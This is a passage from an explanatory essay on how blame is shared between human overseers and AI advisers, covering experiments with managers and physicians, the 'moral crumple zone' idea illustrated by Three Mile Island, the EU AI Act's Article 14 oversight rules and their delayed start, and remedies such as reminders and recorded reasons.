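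Aschauer and colleagues think that managers expect their bosses to accept a human scapegoat more readily than an AI. But in the experiment, the board's rule excused managers equally whether their adviser was a human or an AI, and managers who could blame the AI did report feeling less responsible. Among these 33 managers, those who felt comfortable interacting with the AI changed its forecast by 4.5%, compared with 6.9% for the others. People may therefore become more willing to blame an AI if they can talk to it like a colleague.

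Having a human to blame may also protect people less than they hope. Participants in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* punished people who had followed an AI's advice as much as those who had followed a human's.

### Telling doctors that they are responsible

Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested how responsibility affects doctors by asking 96 licensed physicians to diagnose ten cases adapted from China's medical licensing exam. The physicians gave their own diagnosis, saw one from GPT-5.2 and could revise theirs if the two disagreed. One group had no special instructions. A second group read that physicians were fully responsible, and a third read that physicians and the AI shared responsibility equally. The last group saw reminders about responsibility whenever they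 disagreed with the AI.

| Instructions (24 physicians each) | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.2% | 0.15 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 0.19 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.38 |
| Reminders during disagreements | 71.7% | 0.04 |

One possible reason full responsibility made so little difference is that it raises the blame for both mistakes. If *a* and *b* both double, the threshold in the formula stays the same. Full responsibility might still make doctors more careful, since the study had so few physicians that it could have missed an improvement of almost ten percentage points.

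Sharing responsibility should reduce the blame for accepting wrong AI advice, and physicians in that group did agree with the AI more often than those without instructions. But so did the physicians who saw reminders, and their final diagnostic accuracy was 22 points higher. The groups' first diagnoses were about equally accurate, and these two groups revised them about equally often, so the physicians who saw reminders were either better at choosing which advice to take or luckier. Liu and Wu did not measure how responsible anyone felt, so the reminders may have worked simply by making physicians think again.

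These results also make trust harder to measure. Doctors who accept 95% of an AI's suggestions may trust it, or they may distrust it but fear having to explain why they overruled it. Trust calibration means matching reliance to reliability, and a doctor who relies on an AI to protect herself from blame isn't doing that, even if she knows exactly how reliable it is.

### The moral crumple zone

People can also blame an overseer who had little chance of preventing an accident. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such a person to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator protects the technology instead, by bearing the moral and legal responsibility for a failure that he or she only partly controlled.

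One of her examples is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut itself down as designed and a relief valve opened, but the valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. A backup water supply did not work because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this.

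The operators had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so they inferred its level from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission later found systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures".

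The operators could have prevented much of the damage by leaving the pumps on. This alternative is very easy to imagine because shutting off the pumps was a deliberate action that people controlled and that came late in the chain of events. A water gauge might have worked just as well, but to imagine one, people have to think of a decision engineers made years earlier. They also have to look further back to imagine managers dealing with the clogged filters, which had caused trouble for weeks.

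Elish chose cases that illustrate her idea, so they don't show how often operators take blame that belongs elsewhere. The experiments by Beckers and colleagues are better evidence that the pattern is common, since participants held drivers mostly responsible even when the drivers had almost no time to react.

### Does a named overseer protect the public?

A company may appoint a human overseer to catch mistakes or to take the blame for them. Suppose that software decides 10,000 benefit claims and gets 200 wrong. An official has ten seconds to approve each decision and catches 10 of the mistakes. The other 190 people still get the wrong decision, and each can now say that the official should have noticed. Arnestad and colleagues found that merely having a manual mode increases blame for the human, so the company may benefit from this arrangement even if the public hardly does.

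The best reply is that a named official has a reason to be careful, knowing that someone may ask about any of these decisions. A claimant can also appeal to someone who can't just say that the computer decided. If nobody had to answer for the decisions, the company might check even less.

Aschauer and colleagues' results give this reply some support. Managers corrected the human's bad forecast more when they could not avoid having to justify a large error. But they had the past sales figures and unlimited time, and they could change the forecast to any number. The official with ten seconds has none of these advantages, and the threat of harsher punishment won't provide them.

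We can test whether a company's official is able to catch mistakes by secretly adding claims with known mistakes and counting how many the official finds. It is fair to expect an official who finds most of them to explain the rest, but if the official finds only 5%, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever decided that ten seconds was enough to review a claim.

### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. As the European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out, providers must design these systems so that overseers can, where appropriate and proportionate:

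- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- intervene or bring the system to a safe stop

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, migration, border control and asylum authorities from this rule if they consider it disproportionate.

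These requirements would have addressed some of the problems at Three Mile Island, where operators could intervene but could not see what was happening. They put the duty mainly on the companies that build the systems, and Article 26 adds that organisations using the systems must give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 does not say how much time overseers need or what share of mistakes they have to catch. It also warns about relying too much on AI but does not mention the opposite mistake of overriding it when it is right. This warning might balance a juror's tendency to punish overriding, or it might push a nervous doctor further away from good advice.

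None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date will have to comply only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using an unchanged hiring program that was on the market before December 2027 indefinitely without meeting Article 14.

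### Remedies that mainly move blame

Several proposed remedies change how people judge an overseer without clearly improving the overseer's decisions.

In the brain-bleed experiment, jurors were more lenient toward the radiologist when they knew how often the AI made mistakes. Giving jurors this information may make verdicts fairer, but it comes too late to help the patient. Giving the radiologist the same figures beforehand might help, but she needs to know how often the AI is right when they disagree, which she can't work out from its overall error rate.

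**Comparing the AI with a human baseline** adds some of the missing information, since the radiologist can estimate who is more likely to be right if she knows both error rates. But people don't always use such comparisons well. Many participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments saw a model outperform them and still relied on their own judgment. The comparison doesn't reliably remove blame either, since Arnestad and colleagues' participants still held the human responsible when they knew the AI was the safer driver.

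Mock jurors sided against the radiologist less often when she read the scan before seeing the AI's answer. But according to AJMC, nobody knows whether this would help a radiologist when the AI misses the problem too. In a separate interview with AJMC (2026), Bernstein said that to compare diagnostic performance, researchers need to have radiologists read the same cases under different arrangements. Until they do, the evidence doesn't show that a first reading also protects patients.

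A first reading could still improve decisions if the radiologist has to record it. A hospital could then estimate *q* by looking at every disagreement and checking later whether she or the AI was right. The record would also make it more embarrassing for her to abandon a correct diagnosis and defer to a wrong AI.

**Explaining the AI's answer.** Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024), in *Moral reasoning in a digital age*, asked 410 people to sort photographs of mushrooms into edible and inedible with the help of an AI. Some saw only the AI's answers, while others also saw which parts of each picture had most influenced the answer and examples of similar mushrooms. Participants then imagined following the AI's advice and poisoning a friend. Those who had seen explanations blamed the AI slightly less (3.72 out of 7, compared with 4.15), but did not reliably blame themselves more.

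A second study with 501 people tested three kinds of explanation separately and did not replicate the effect on blame for the AI. Average blame for the AI was 4.72 without explanations and between 4.53 and 4.62 with them. People who blamed the AI more did not blame themselves less, so there was little sign that they were using it as a scapegoat. Participants blamed themselves somewhat more if they thought they could have recognised the mistake, as the path model predicts.

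Explanations may improve decisions more than they change blame. Leichtmann and colleagues cite their own 2023 experiment at an art festival, in which explanations improved people's decisions about mushrooms. But a convincing explanation of a wrong answer could make decisions worse, so anyone introducing explanations should test whether people get better at rejecting wrong answers, not just more willing to accept any answer.

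### Remedies that could improve decisions

The reminders in Liu and Wu's experiment have the most direct evidence, because physicians who saw them were more accurate and better calibrated. The experiment needs to be repeated in a real hospital, with more than 24 physicians per group. Liu and Wu also warn that physicians may start to ignore the reminders after seeing them many times.

Asking doctors to record their reasons could also help. *Augmentation or erosion?* supports a recommendation that clinicians write down why they accepted or rejected an AI's advice, and give a reason beyond the fact that the AI advised it. Recording reasons for both choices matters because a hospital that asks for them only when doctors override the AI makes overriding more work, and will probably get more deference whether or not the AI's advice is good. Aschauer and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Fildes and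 Goodwin in which forecasters changed forecasts less often, and by smaller amounts, if they had to explain their changes in writing.

Incident reviews could address both blame and its causes if they look beyond the last person who could have acted. For each change that might have prevented the accident, investigators would ask whether it was possible at the time, how likely it was to work, and what other accidents it might have caused. At Three Mile Island, they would consider the lack of a water gauge and of earlier repairs, as well as the operators' decision to turn off the pumps. The presidential commission did some of this, and one of its main recommendations was to design control systems around the people who use them.

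No experiment has compared such reviews with ordinary ones, so we don't know whether they lead to fairer blame or fewer accidents. Byrne found that a stated alternative displaces the ones people would have imagined. This gives some reason for hope, but also for care in how investigators publish their results. If the summary mentions only the operator's mistake, readers may never think of the gauge, even if the full report discusses it at length.
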